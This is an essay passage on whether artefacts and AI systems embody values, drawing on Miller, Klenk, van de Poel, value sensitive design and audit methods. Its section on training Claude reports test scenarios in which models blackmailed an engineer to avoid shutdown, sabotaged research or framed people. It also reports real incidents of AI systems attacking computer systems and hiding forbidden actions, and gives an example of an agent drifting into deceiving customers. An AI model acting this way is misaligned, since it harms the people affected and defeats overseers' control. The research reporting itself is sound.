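Miller rejects both premises of Pitt's argument. A value can be embedded without being easy to notice, and it may be more effective for that reason. Some city benches have high bars between the seats that keep homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by never think about it. Heyndels replies that this shows only that some values are hard to identify, whereas Pitt's premise requires that people be able to identify them somehow. That seems right, so Pitt's critics need to show that people can identify values in artefacts.

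Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. The last condition is strict. Someone could defend the bars on a bench as armrests that help older people stand up, and an investigator would then have to ask whether bars of that height and spacing help anyone stand.

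The test is meant to be sufficient, not necessary, and Miller admits that some of the best-known cases fail it. These include an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and early colour film, which captured pale skin much better than dark skin and which laboratories calibrated with a photograph of a white woman. Miller suggests that these failures may reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs mattered. That is possible, but as with the oximeters, results alone can't establish what the makers were thinking.

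Miller answers Pitt's question about whose values the stadium embodies by drawing a comparison to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people accept it, but one sceptic can't make it worthless. An artefact's physical features also limit what people can plausibly see in it. For example, nobody would take a dozen shabby benches beside a field for a monument to a university's prestige.

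Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing out that artefacts last. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people. Doing so now would mean digging up much of it and moving water pipes and power lines, which Miller considers practically impossible. Computer systems can be almost as hard to change. In 2015 a single Commodore Amiga from the 1980s still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. A replacement would have cost at least $1.5 million, so the schools kept the Amiga and occasionally called back the man who had programmed it as a high-school student. Organisations often keep old software because nobody remembers everything it does and they fear that changing it might break something.

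Pitt could say that a record can also outlast its author. But a staircase keeps some disabled passengers off a platform even if everyone now running the railway wishes it were a ramp, whereas a planner's diary dismissing those passengers does not stop them from reaching the platform. Although laws and customs also persist, and a company can change some software overnight, Miller shows that an artefact can go on favouring some people after everyone who wanted or accepted this has gone.

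### The rifle in space

Opponents of neutrality disagree about what an embedded value depends on, and so about cases such as a gun floating through empty space. Miller holds that values in artefacts are relative to a way of ranking some states of affairs above others and to a context of use in which people can apply that ranking. The gun has neither, so it is neutral. If aliens whom it can't harm find it, it doesn't embody for them the values it may embody for humans.

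Klenk thinks that an AK-47 on an uninhabited planet keeps its affordance, and therefore whatever value there is in enabling people to kill, because someone who arrived and wanted to shoot it could. Miller requires a context to exist, but for Klenk it is enough that the rifle would enable killing under the right conditions.

Many properties of things depend on something else. A key opens a door only if there is a matching lock, but it doesn't follow that the lock does the opening. Similarly, if an artefact's value disappears when the people do, it doesn't follow that the value was in the people all along, though Pitt might read Miller's verdict as conceding this.

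The disagreement between Miller and Klenk is harder to dismiss because a similar case could easily arise on Earth. The company behind the leaking calendar might delete every copy except one and seal that copy in a vault. On Klenk's view, the program keeps its negative value because it can still give outsiders access to people's contacts under the right conditions. On Miller's view, it keeps that value only if a sealed vault counts as a context of use. Miller thinks an artefact can embody a value even when nobody is using it, so a loaded gun in a bedroom drawer isn't neutral. But Miller doesn't say at what point between the drawer and deep space an artefact stops having a context of use.

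Klenk avoids drawing a line by grading affordances according to how many people could exercise them and how normal the circumstances are. The rifle's negative value should then be close to nothing in space and grow as the rifle gets nearer to people. This answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to destroy the last copy of the calendar, because they need to know what effects it would have if it were released.

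### How much of the dispute is verbal?

Instead of saying "the oximeter is biased", people could say that nurses who rely on an oximeter with this calibration are more likely to miss low oxygen in dark-skinned patients. The two claims lead to the same predictions as long as the second mentions the calibration, whereas a claim that blames only the nurses would lead to different predictions.

| Claim | New nurses, same oximeter | Same nurses, recalibrated oximeter |
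|---|---|---|
| The oximeter is biased | The error remains | The error shrinks |
| Nurses using an oximeter with this calibration get biased readings | The error remains | The error shrinks |
| The nurses are biased | The error may shrink | The error remains |

Brey's disagreement with the weak neutrality thesis is therefore mostly about wording. Peterson and Spahn can describe every pattern that a causalist can, though less concisely. Pitt's disagreement with Brey is less a matter of wording, because Pitt wants to replace talk of values in artefacts with talk of what people endorse. That replacement fails for the subway if nobody alive endorses keeping disabled people out. Pitt would then have to describe the effects of the staircases, which is the causalist's description without the word "value".

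Most duties also stay the same when the wording changes. If nurses get biased readings because of the calibration, the manufacturer has the same reason to correct it under either wording. Miller thinks at least one duty is different, and argues for this from Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. Katz found that the camps' furnaces, unlike ordinary crematorium furnaces, had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and didn't keep one person's ashes apart from another's. Miller argues that if such things are neutral, an engineer deciding whether to build them has to weigh possible good uses against bad ones, and an extreme emergency might justify building them, but that if they are inherently evil, nobody should build them even then.

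The inference from "embodies a disvalue" to "nobody may ever build it" is too quick. On Brey's account, for example, an artefact can have an embedded disvalue and still be worth having on balance. An absolute ban needs a further moral principle, such as that no one may build machinery for mass killing, and a defender of neutrality can adopt that principle as a rule about what people may do. Miller may still be right that that principle comes more naturally to someone who doesn't think of the furnaces as neutral equipment.

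People also disagree about how each way of speaking affects the sense of responsibility. Pitt thinks that talk of values in machines lets people blame the machine, and Peterson and Spahn have a similar worry. Miller replies that arms companies escape blame by calling their products neutral tools. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that he had exploited the technician's "often blind devotion to his task" and connected that devotion with the apparent moral neutrality of technology. Speer had his own reasons to tell the story that way, and one memoir can't establish which excuse is more common. Both excuses are bad, because someone who chooses to fire a gun is responsible for the shot, and the people who designed and sold it can also be responsible for what they made easy.

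Johnson and Verdicchio's practical worry is that talk of embedded values encourages people to think that better code will solve the problem. Whether better code is the right repair depends on the case. An oximeter needs a better calibration curve, whatever else hospitals do. The job advertisement could reach more women if the network changed its auction, but also if the employer raised its bid, which would require no new code.

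## Can values be embedded in systems that learn?

A programmer who wanted the old residency match to favour students could rewrite the steps that decided who made the offers. Nobody can edit a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this way, because nobody wrote the steps it follows. Its developers choose a general structure, a huge collection of text and a training goal. A training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well against the goal, so no single line of code makes the model polite or makes it prefer some job applicants to others.

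The hospital risk score also learned from data, but it had one task, and researchers could trace its bias to a single decision, the choice of cost as its target. A language model might write a eulogy and also sort a company's email. Its developers chose the data and the training goal, not each of these behaviours, so an intentionalist has to say how much of the behaviour they designed. The problem for a causalist is that a tendency may appear in one kind of task but not in another, and further training may remove it.

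Robots that keep learning after they leave the factory are a harder case still. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) distinguish robots that only work out how to reach a goal somebody else set from robots that choose their own intermediate goals. A robot capable of open-ended learning is meant to learn as much as it can, guided by signals such as novelty or surprise. A household robot of this kind might learn to open the medicine cabinet simply because it had never done so before, and its makers could hardly have written a use plan that covered this.

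Van Lier and colleagues conclude that designers can't fully align such robots with human values, and should make sure that the remaining failures do little harm. They compare this to building a playground, where nobody can predict how a child will fall, but a builder can limit the height of the climbing frame and put soft ground under it. The comparison helps the intentionalist. Designers can design for a value without choosing every event in which it matters, so a playground with soft ground can embody safety even though its designers foresaw no particular fall.

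*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi 2021) also offers the causalist some support. It argues that developers can load a richer set of values into AI than into simple artefacts, because AI can respond to its surroundings in many more ways. It makes little sense to ask whether a pencil is compassionate, but Gabriel and Ghazavi say that to ask this about an AI system is to ask what it would do across a wide variety of circumstances. This standing disposition is close to Brey's idea of a tendency, but it also covers circumstances that may never arise in ordinary use.

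### Van de Poel's five components

Van de Poel extends the intentionalist account to AI. He starts from sociotechnical systems, which consist of technical artefacts, people, and institutions, his word for the rules that people follow. AI systems add artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are programs or robots that act without direct control, interact with their surroundings, and adapt. Technical norms are rules in code that regulate these agents, much as institutions regulate people.

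A hospital that uses AI to assign beds might have all five:

| Component | Example | Can it embody a value? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefact | Sensors that detect which beds are free | Yes, if its designers designed it for the value and it serves the value as a result |
| Institution | A rule that the sickest patients get beds first | Yes, if people designed it for the value and following it serves the value |
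| Human agent | A ward manager | No. She has values and can embed them in other things, but nobody designed her |
| Artificial agent | A program that learns how to assign beds | Yes, but it can't embed values in other things, because it has no intentions |
| Technical norm | A coded limit that stops the program from moving patients out of intensive care | Yes, if human designers designed it for the value and it serves the value when the program runs |

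Few AI systems have a single designer who planned the whole system. The hospital may have bought the sensors years before it bought the program. Van de Poel therefore sets a weaker condition for systems than for artefacts. A system *S* embodies a value *V* if *S* serves *V* because of the components that somebody designed for *V*.

On this definition, the hospital's system could embody fairness because of the rule about the sickest patients, even if the program's developers cared only about filling beds quickly. A chatbot service could embody safety because a separate filter blocks instructions for making poisons. The model behind the filter might still produce such instructions, so a copy of the model without the filter would lack that safety. Van de Poel thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into the agents themselves. Technical norms may sometimes be a better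 target, and he suggests preventing the system from changing some of them.

### Values that a system picks up or loses

Some programs represent moral categories explicitly and use them to choose actions. Van de Poel thinks that whether such a program embodies values depends on where the representations came from. It typically embodies some values if its designers built in an ethical theory from the top down. A program that picks up its values from its environment embodies none at first, and it may also pick up disvalues, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did when it learned abuse from strangers.

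This distinction is hard to maintain when developers choose an environment for what a system will learn there. A company might fill its training data with honest conversations because it wants an honest model. The model then learns honesty from examples, but the company has tried to give it the capacity to serve honesty, which meets Kroes and van de Poel's low threshold for "designed for". Dog breeders similarly select for gentleness without writing the genes. Van de Poel's claim is more convincing when developers leave the environment to chance, as Microsoft largely did with Tay.

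Learning can also remove a value. Van de Poel says that an artificial agent "disembodies" a value it once embodied if it adapts so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances. Suppose an airline trains an agent to tell customers truthfully whether they are owed a refund, then lets it keep learning from their ratings. Customers give truthful refusals an average of two stars and evasive answers an average of four. If the agent adjusts towards whatever earns more stars, it will become evasive, even though the airline's managers still want it to be honest.

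Van de Poel can say that the agent has lost honesty, but not that it now embodies dishonesty, because nobody designed it to deceive. On his account, learning can remove a value from a system without anyone's help but can't add one. This has some plausibility, since rot can stop a roof from being watertight but wouldn't be expected to build one. But the airline's agent has also acquired something through learning, because it now regularly and profitably misleads customers. For a causalist, the same process removed one embedded value and added an embedded disvalue, and the only complication is that a claim about what the agent embodies must specify a time.

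His practical advice is much the same as a causalist's. He recommends monitoring and redesign for technology in general, and for agents that learn, he says developers should also restrict how they can adapt. He adds that agents with explicit representations of values might be easier to protect against drift, provided that somebody can build a good representation.

### Can a computational model carry a value?

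*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* bases its argument on artificial agents' ability to choose between options, which van de Poel's argument does not require. Pitt defines a value as a motivating endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and the paper uses this definition against him. Bridges don't endorse or decide anything, but an artificial agent pursues goals, which represent a preferred state of the world, and chooses actions that bring that state closer. The paper concludes that an agent has a moral value embedded in it if an internal model ranks its options by how moral they are and the agent reliably acts on the ranking.

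The requirement of an internal ranking excludes cash machines. A cash machine behaves honestly in that it displays the right balance, but it has no representation of honesty to use in ranking options. An agent in a bookshop with no cameras could have such a representation, and would use it to rank returning an expensive book to the shelf above stealing it.

One way to build such a model is with an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's moral judgements that scores each action the agent is considering. Suppose stealing the book would earn the agent 5 points towards its goal and returning it would earn 3. If the conscience deducts 4 points for theft and nothing for returning the book, stealing scores 1 and returning scores 3, so the agent returns it. Another way is to instruct a language model to be good, which the argument's defenders call "ethical prompting".

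They support the argument with results from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which researchers labelled actions such as killing, stealing and betrayal. An agent with an artificial conscience behaved better than the same agent without one on ten measures of wrongdoing, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. An agent based on the language model GPT-4 behaved better with an ethical prompt on every measure except deception, where it was slightly worse. This exception is awkward because the paper's example of an ethical prompt includes an instruction not to lie. The games also rewarded some immoral actions, and an agent told to ignore its achievements behaved best of all.

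These results are good evidence that developers can shift an agent's choices towards a value, but weaker evidence that the value is in the model. The next customer can delete the prompt, so it seems better to attribute the value to the model and prompt together. Pitt could also deny that a ranking amounts to an endorsement, since a chess program ranks moves without caring about chess. A causalist doesn't need to settle that, and would say the cash machine has an embedded value as well as the agent, because the machine's honesty is at least as reliable.

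The argument doesn't settle whether designers must intend a value for a system to embody it. All its examples involve deliberate design, and its defenders say only that intention gives one more reason to think a system isn't neutral.

### Written descriptions of how a model should behave

Klenk objected that outsiders can rarely discover what designers intended, but two leading AI companies now publish their intentions. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave. The revision organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said it did this because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover, and need to understand what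 people want and value to use good judgement.

The document gives some explanation of each value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build on the model direct it within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits. Much of OpenAI's intention is therefore to serve other people's intentions, like a use plan that customers complete themselves.

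Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* does a similar job for the Claude models. It describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have. It is written mainly for Claude to read, and Anthropic uses it in training. The list of authors poses a small puzzle for intentionalists, because Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) credit several Claude models as well as people. Van de Poel holds that artificial agents can't embed values because they have no intentions, so on his view the human authors have to supply all of the intention, no matter how much of the text Claude wrote.

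A published document is much better evidence of intention than the shape of a finished product. But intending a value is only one of the intentionalist's conditions, and both companies admit their models may fall short of what they intend. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

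A document can also leave the designer's intention unclear when values conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the revised Spec is similar in substance to the old one, which he considers solid. His main new criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If two values conflict and neither the document nor the training settles which should take priority, the designer may have no intention about that conflict for the model to embody.

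### Training a model to have the intended values

Anthropic's researchers have tested whether training can turn such a document into behaviour. They started from the finding that, in fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) took Claude Sonnet 4, an older model whose initial training predated the publication of these scenarios, and trained copies of it on different data. They then gave each copy tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

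Training the model on thousands of examples in which the assistant behaved well when faced with similar temptations barely helped. It worked much better when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. In the most efficient data, the user rather than the assistant faced the dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice in line with the constitution.

| Extra training data | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Average rate of misbehaviour in the three tests |
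|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

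These comparisons bear on the intentionalist's third condition, that the artefact serves the value *because* its designers designed it to. That condition is usually hard to check, but here the researchers trained copies of the same model with and without the material they had designed for the purpose, so the difference in behaviour is good evidence of what the design contributed. The 15 per cent in the table also shows that deliberate effort to embed a value can accomplish very little.

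Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which an AI behaves admirably. None of this material was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of it cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

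A system can pass a test without having the value that the test is supposed to measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on imitation temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. A causalist would say that Sonnet 4.5 had a tendency to resist temptation in blackmail scenarios, but not a general tendency to act well.

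The AI's name could matter too. Before any of the extra training, Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model had partly stopped acting as the character its safety training had shaped, and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AIs. A shop that calls its Claude-based assistant "Max" is using the model properly, so if a value lapsed under the new name, it would lapse in proper use.

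The researchers work for the company whose models they tested. They acknowledge that their scenarios cover only some kinds of misconduct, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Seven months later, their colleague Jack Lindsey gave a gloomier general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

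The two reports are compatible, since one describes methods that carried over unusually well and the other describes what commonly happens. But together they make "suitable circumstances" hard for the intentionalist to define. If only circumstances like those in training are suitable, a model can embody honesty while lying in most of the situations its users put it in, and embodying a value becomes as easy as it was for the password program that nobody could use properly. If every ordinary use is suitable, few developers can be confident that their models embody any value on the list. It seems more accurate to specify where a value holds, as with the old car that was safe only for its passengers.

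### Preferences that nobody specified

Models also acquire leanings that appear in no company's document. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and then looked for a set of scores that would explain the answers. Each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a spread *σ*, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *A* over *B* is then

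P(*A* over *B*) = Φ((*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*) ÷ √(*σ<sub>A</sub>*² + *σ<sub>B</sub>*²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *A* is one point better on average and both spreads are 1, the model should pick *A* about 76 per cent of the time. A model that preferred *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* would fit no set of scores well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the answers of more capable models fitted such scores better. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value people's lives differently depending on their country. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI intended this.

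Researchers disagree about how much such answers reveal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural values models seem to express can change with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose is one such change in format. Suppose a model would answer "both lives matter equally" 95 times in 100 if allowed, but picks the first country 60 times in 100 when it must name one. The lean is real, but reporting only that the model prefers the first country's citizens would be misleading.

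Hiring gives a more practical example. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. He presented each pair again with the names swapped, so that differences in the CVs would cancel out. The models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9 per cent of the time. They also tended to favour whichever candidate came first in the prompt. The models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

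Nobody outside the companies can say where the preference for women's names came from because, as with the oximeters, the cause can't be inferred from the outcomes alone. The models may have learned it from their data, or training meant to reduce prejudice against women may have overcorrected.

A causalist can ignore how the preference arose but has to ask which uses are central. Comparing applicants is the central use of a recruitment tool built on one of these models, so unfairness to men would be embedded in that tool if the preference persisted there. For the general-purpose model, comparing applicants is one use among thousands, and Brey's requirement that an effect appear in all central uses is far too strict. The causalist would do better to attribute to the model a tendency limited to comparisons of named people. The preference for lives in some countries over others is a weaker case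 still, because few people ask a chatbot to weigh Norwegian lives against Brazilian ones. Until somebody shows that this preference affects common tasks such as allocating aid or summarising news, a causalist has little reason to call it an embedded disvalue. On the causalist account, a preference acquired in training can be embedded even if nobody chose it, but a questionnaire alone can't establish that it is.

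For an intentionalist, neither preference is embodied, because nobody designed the models to have it. Choosing the data that produced a preference doesn't make the preference intended, just as choosing an engine doesn't make exhaust fumes a car designer's aim. If a developer had added data in order to favour women, an intentionalist would count that preference as embodied.

The published documents improve the intentionalist's position in one respect. If a company has promised in writing that its model will treat people fairly, and has trained it for fairness, then a model that marks down men's CVs fails at something its designers set out to do. Van de Poel's reply about echo chambers, that the recommender fails to embody truth, did not identify a failure of this kind, because it applied equally to a kettle. The document supplies the intention for the values it names, so long as the company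 really trains the model to follow them, and it gives outsiders a standard for judging the model.

It does not address a harm that the document never mentions. If a company wrote a shorter specification, its model would have fewer intended values to fall short of, even if the model behaved the same way.

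## What does the choice between the accounts change for designers, auditors and courts?

A developer's list of intended values may leave out some harms, so it matters how the list is drawn up. The best-known method is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the 1990s. Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2003), in *Value Sensitive Design*, divide the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A team moves back and forth between them and revises each as it learns from the others.

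In the conceptual investigation, the team works out which values are at stake, what they mean and whom the system will affect. Some of these people, the "indirect stakeholders", never use it. Doctors, nurses and insurers use a hospital's records system, for example, but the privacy at risk belongs to the patients. The empirical investigation studies people, through interviews, experiments or observation, and may reveal that they don't act on the values they profess. The technical investigation studies the technology itself. For example, blurring the picture on a video link between two offices gives people more privacy but makes it harder for their colleagues to see who is at their desk.

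Friedman and her co-authors hold that a technology's features support some values more readily than others, but that its actual use depends on what people want to do with it, so designers don't simply inscribe values in a machine. A causalist and an intentionalist could therefore both use the method. The intentionalist would probably focus most on the values the team has decided to support, and the causalist on indirect stakeholders, whom the system may harm without anyone having thought about them.

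### From informed consent to a coloured sidebar

The fullest example concerns cookies. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission reported that 59 per cent of websites that collected identifying information did so without telling visitors or asking for consent. In a poll the same year, 88 per cent of users wanted sites to ask. Friedman and several colleagues set out to build informed consent into a web browser.

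They first split informed consent into five conditions, drawing on ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. People must receive accurate information about the likely harms and benefits (disclosure) and interpret it correctly (comprehension). Nobody may coerce them (voluntariness), they must be capable of deciding (competence), and they must have a clear opportunity to refuse, then or later (agreement).

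The team then compared these conditions with how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had developed since 1995. Cookies had become more visible, and users had more ways to refuse them. But in 1999 neither browser explained what harm or good a particular cookie might do. Internet Explorer users who disliked third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time. The default setting was still to accept all cookies, as it had been in 1995.

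Next the team modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. Whenever a site set a cookie, an entry appeared in a sidebar, in red if the cookie came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking the entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

Trials during this work exposed a gap in the original concept. A browser could meet all five conditions by interrupting its user about every cookie, but people who face a stream of trivial questions may have stopped paying attention by the time an important one arrives. Others get so annoyed that they accept or decline everything automatically. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction.

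If the new sidebar worked, causalists and intentionalists would agree that the modified browser embeds informed consent. They would differ over the old browsers, which accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. A causalist would call this an embedded disvalue because it undermines consent in nearly all ordinary browsing. An intentionalist would first ask whether somebody chose the default to keep users uninformed or only to make websites run smoothly.

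### Do intended values survive use?

Albrechtslund (2007), in *Ethics and technology design*, objects that value sensitive design tacitly assumes that people will use a technology more or less as its designers intended. He calls this the "positivist problem". Following the philosopher Don Ihde, he argues that technologies are "multistable", meaning they have no fixed meaning apart from their uses and can settle into many different uses. A camper can use a screwdriver as a tent peg, and a painter can use one to scratch a canvas. Designers can anticipate some uses but can never list them all.

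Albrechtslund's main example is an "augmented window" that Friedman's group tested. The researchers covered an office window with a large screen showing a live view of the plaza outside, to find out whether a picture of nature would benefit workers as much as the real thing. The camera also filmed everyone who walked past. Office workers can watch passers-by through ordinary glass too, but Albrechtslund points out that a digital system lets people store, enlarge and distribute the pictures.

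This is a good example of an unplanned use, but an odd one to hold against the method, because the researchers had noticed the problem themselves. They surveyed 750 people in the plaza, interviewed 30, and found that the people on camera worried more about some uses of the pictures than the people watching did. The 2003 account of the method also acknowledges that a screwdriver can be used to pry things open or dig up weeds.

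Van de Poel accepts that design doesn't fully determine use, but replies that it still determines which actions are available to users. One of Albrechtslund's own suggestions, to build the augmented window without storage or zoom, relies on the same point. His more lasting point is that buyers who believe a product's makers have designed the ethical problems out of it may stop looking for new ones. Van de Poel is nearly as cautious. He writes that there are no good methods yet for validating that a design embeds the intended values, and he prefers the phrase "design for privacy" to "privacy by design".

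### When values conflict

If the office workers love the screen and the people in the plaza hate it, value sensitive design requires designers to take both groups seriously but doesn't settle which should prevail. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that the method lacks the ethical theory it would need to answer such questions. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* divides this criticism into three parts: practitioners can present their own moral views as though the method had produced them, they may treat whatever stakeholders value as worth valuing, and they can't justify the trade-offs they make between values.

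Brey noticed that value sensitive design treats certain moral values as valid whether or not a particular group accepts them, but also requires designers to balance the values that stakeholders actually hold. In his view, the method gives no principled way to resolve conflicts between the two. Albrechtslund raises the worry more starkly by asking whether a team could apply the method to the values of Nazi Germany.

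Van de Poel would answer no, because he separates what people consider important from what they have reason to value. Some people find it important to treat other races differently, but this doesn't make discrimination valuable. Designers should therefore examine stakeholders' values critically, ideally by deliberating with them. But he doesn't want to build one moral theory into the method, since designers work among people who disagree about morality. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Friedman and her co-author David Hendry avoid committing themselves for much the same reason.

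A theory would help less than the critics suggest. A team of utilitarians could calculate an answer about the plaza, but would still have to persuade everyone who isn't a utilitarian. Many conflicts also have an engineering solution. The team could point the camera over people's heads at the trees, an example of what van de Poel calls "innovation". Designers can also set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum, or look for another reasonable way to specify one of the values.

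These strategies sometimes fail. A lighter car burns less fuel but has less room for heavy safety features, so someone has to decide how much safety to give up. The critics are right that this is a moral decision by particular people, who should publicly take responsibility for it.

### What one designer can do

Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that a designer who gets all of this right may still change nothing, because most ethics tools for software designers assume a power over products that individual employees rarely have. He describes "Francine", who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and her co-workers learned that a client who wanted help with its installation of the company's software was involved in harming migrant families trying to cross borders. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter of protest. Her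 immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job". The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

Francine's complaint was about a customer, not a feature, so a better design method would probably not have helped her. But Wong cites much other research in which business priorities and a lack of authority hindered people trying to change the product itself. Manders-Huits and Zimmer (2009), in *Values and Pragmatic Action*, found similar problems in two attempts to bring ethical expertise into technical teams. According to the review *Ethics and Values in Design*, one difficulty was establishing what role an advocate for values should have on such a team.

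Wong recommends that researchers also work on law and policy and try to change how companies make decisions, for example by redesigning their privacy reviews. This advice suits both accounts, because on either one a designer's good intention doesn't embed privacy in a system if management cuts the privacy feature before release.

### Looking for values nobody has noticed

Auditors usually arrive after these decisions, and often without access to the people who made them. Brey's "disclosive" computer ethics is a method for this situation. It concentrates on practices that are "morally opaque", either because few people know about them or because they look harmless. Brey separates three levels of research:

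1. At the *disclosure* level, researchers take a system and a loosely defined value, and investigate whether the system tends to promote or harm that value.
2. At the *theoretical* level, they refine the idea of the value if the technology has raised questions that existing moral theory can't answer.
3. At the *application* level, they bring theory and findings together to judge the system and recommend what to do.

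Plagiarism software can illustrate the division of labour. An auditor working at the disclosure level might discover that a program flags repeated strings of words. Such a program would flag a student who relies on stock phrases because she is writing in her second language, and miss one who paid a stranger for an original essay. At the theoretical level, the question is whether fairness requires catching all cheats equally or mainly sparing the innocent. The university's decision whether to drop the program, or just stop treating a flag as an accusation, belongs to the application level.

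Brey prefers to begin with common-sense definitions because an audit that starts from a contested theory of privacy will convince only people who accept that theory. He also thinks the first level needs computer scientists and social scientists as well as philosophers, since the moral problem may lie in a technical detail or in how an institution uses the output.

Brey proposed four values as starting points: justice, autonomy, democracy and privacy. Lucas Introna objected to choosing values in advance. In *Disclosive ethics and information technology*, Introna (2005) describes design as a process of closure and information technology as unusually hard to scrutinise. According to Brey, Introna wants researchers to reveal whatever politics, interests and values a system hides, without first ranking which ones ought to be realised.

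Introna has a point, because a checklist affects what auditors look for. An auditor using Brey's four values could list an oximeter that misreads dark skin under one of them, but would have no heading for an oximeter that misreads everybody. Brey says the list is incomplete, which helps, though auditors short of time tend to check what is on the form. On the other hand, every system has countless effects, and a researcher with no values in mind has no reason to report one rather than another. Brey adds that a study of how computers redistribute power isn't ethics unless it makes the moral question explicit. A sensible auditor could start from a published list and leave time for people affected by the system to add to it.

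### What an audit can't show

Work at the disclosure level is causalist. An auditor might send a recruitment program 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age, which is 30 in one and 60 in the other. If the program accepts only the younger applicant in 300 pairs and only the older one in 20, the auditor has good evidence that age affects the outcome, because nothing else varied.

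As with the oximeters, the same result may reveal nothing about intention. By Bayes' rule,

odds of intent after the audit = odds before × (probability of the result if intended ÷ probability of the result if accidental)

Somebody might have tuned the program to prefer younger applicants, or it might have learned the preference from the records of a company that used to hire mostly recent graduates. If the 300 rejections are equally likely under both histories, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the rejections don't change the odds.

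An outcome helps to show intent when it is unlikely to be an accident. In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant had reapplied with a more recent date of birth and been offered an interview, which amounts to an audit with a single pair of applications.

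A sharp cut-off can be strong evidence of intent. In an invented example, an investigator puts the odds of intent at 1 to 9 before seeing the cut-off. She estimates that half of all deliberate age filters would have a cut-off at a round number, but only one accidental bias in a hundred would. Such a cut-off is therefore 50 times as likely if the filter was deliberate (0.5 ÷ 0.01), so the odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85 per cent.

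Most biases in learned systems are smoother than that, so an intentionalist auditor will usually need design records before saying what values a program embodies, while a causalist auditor can rely on the test. Both should give the same recommendation to an employer considering buying the program.

### Intent and effect in American law

Courts also have to decide whether a harmful pattern is enough. The standard analysis for software, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, examines how data mining could disadvantage groups that American employment law protects. A company may choose a biased target to predict, train on records of past prejudice, or use information that stands in for race or sex. A prejudiced manager could do any of these on purpose and use the software to conceal it, which Barocas and Selbst call "masking", but they stressed that the same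 practices can occur without any intent to discriminate.

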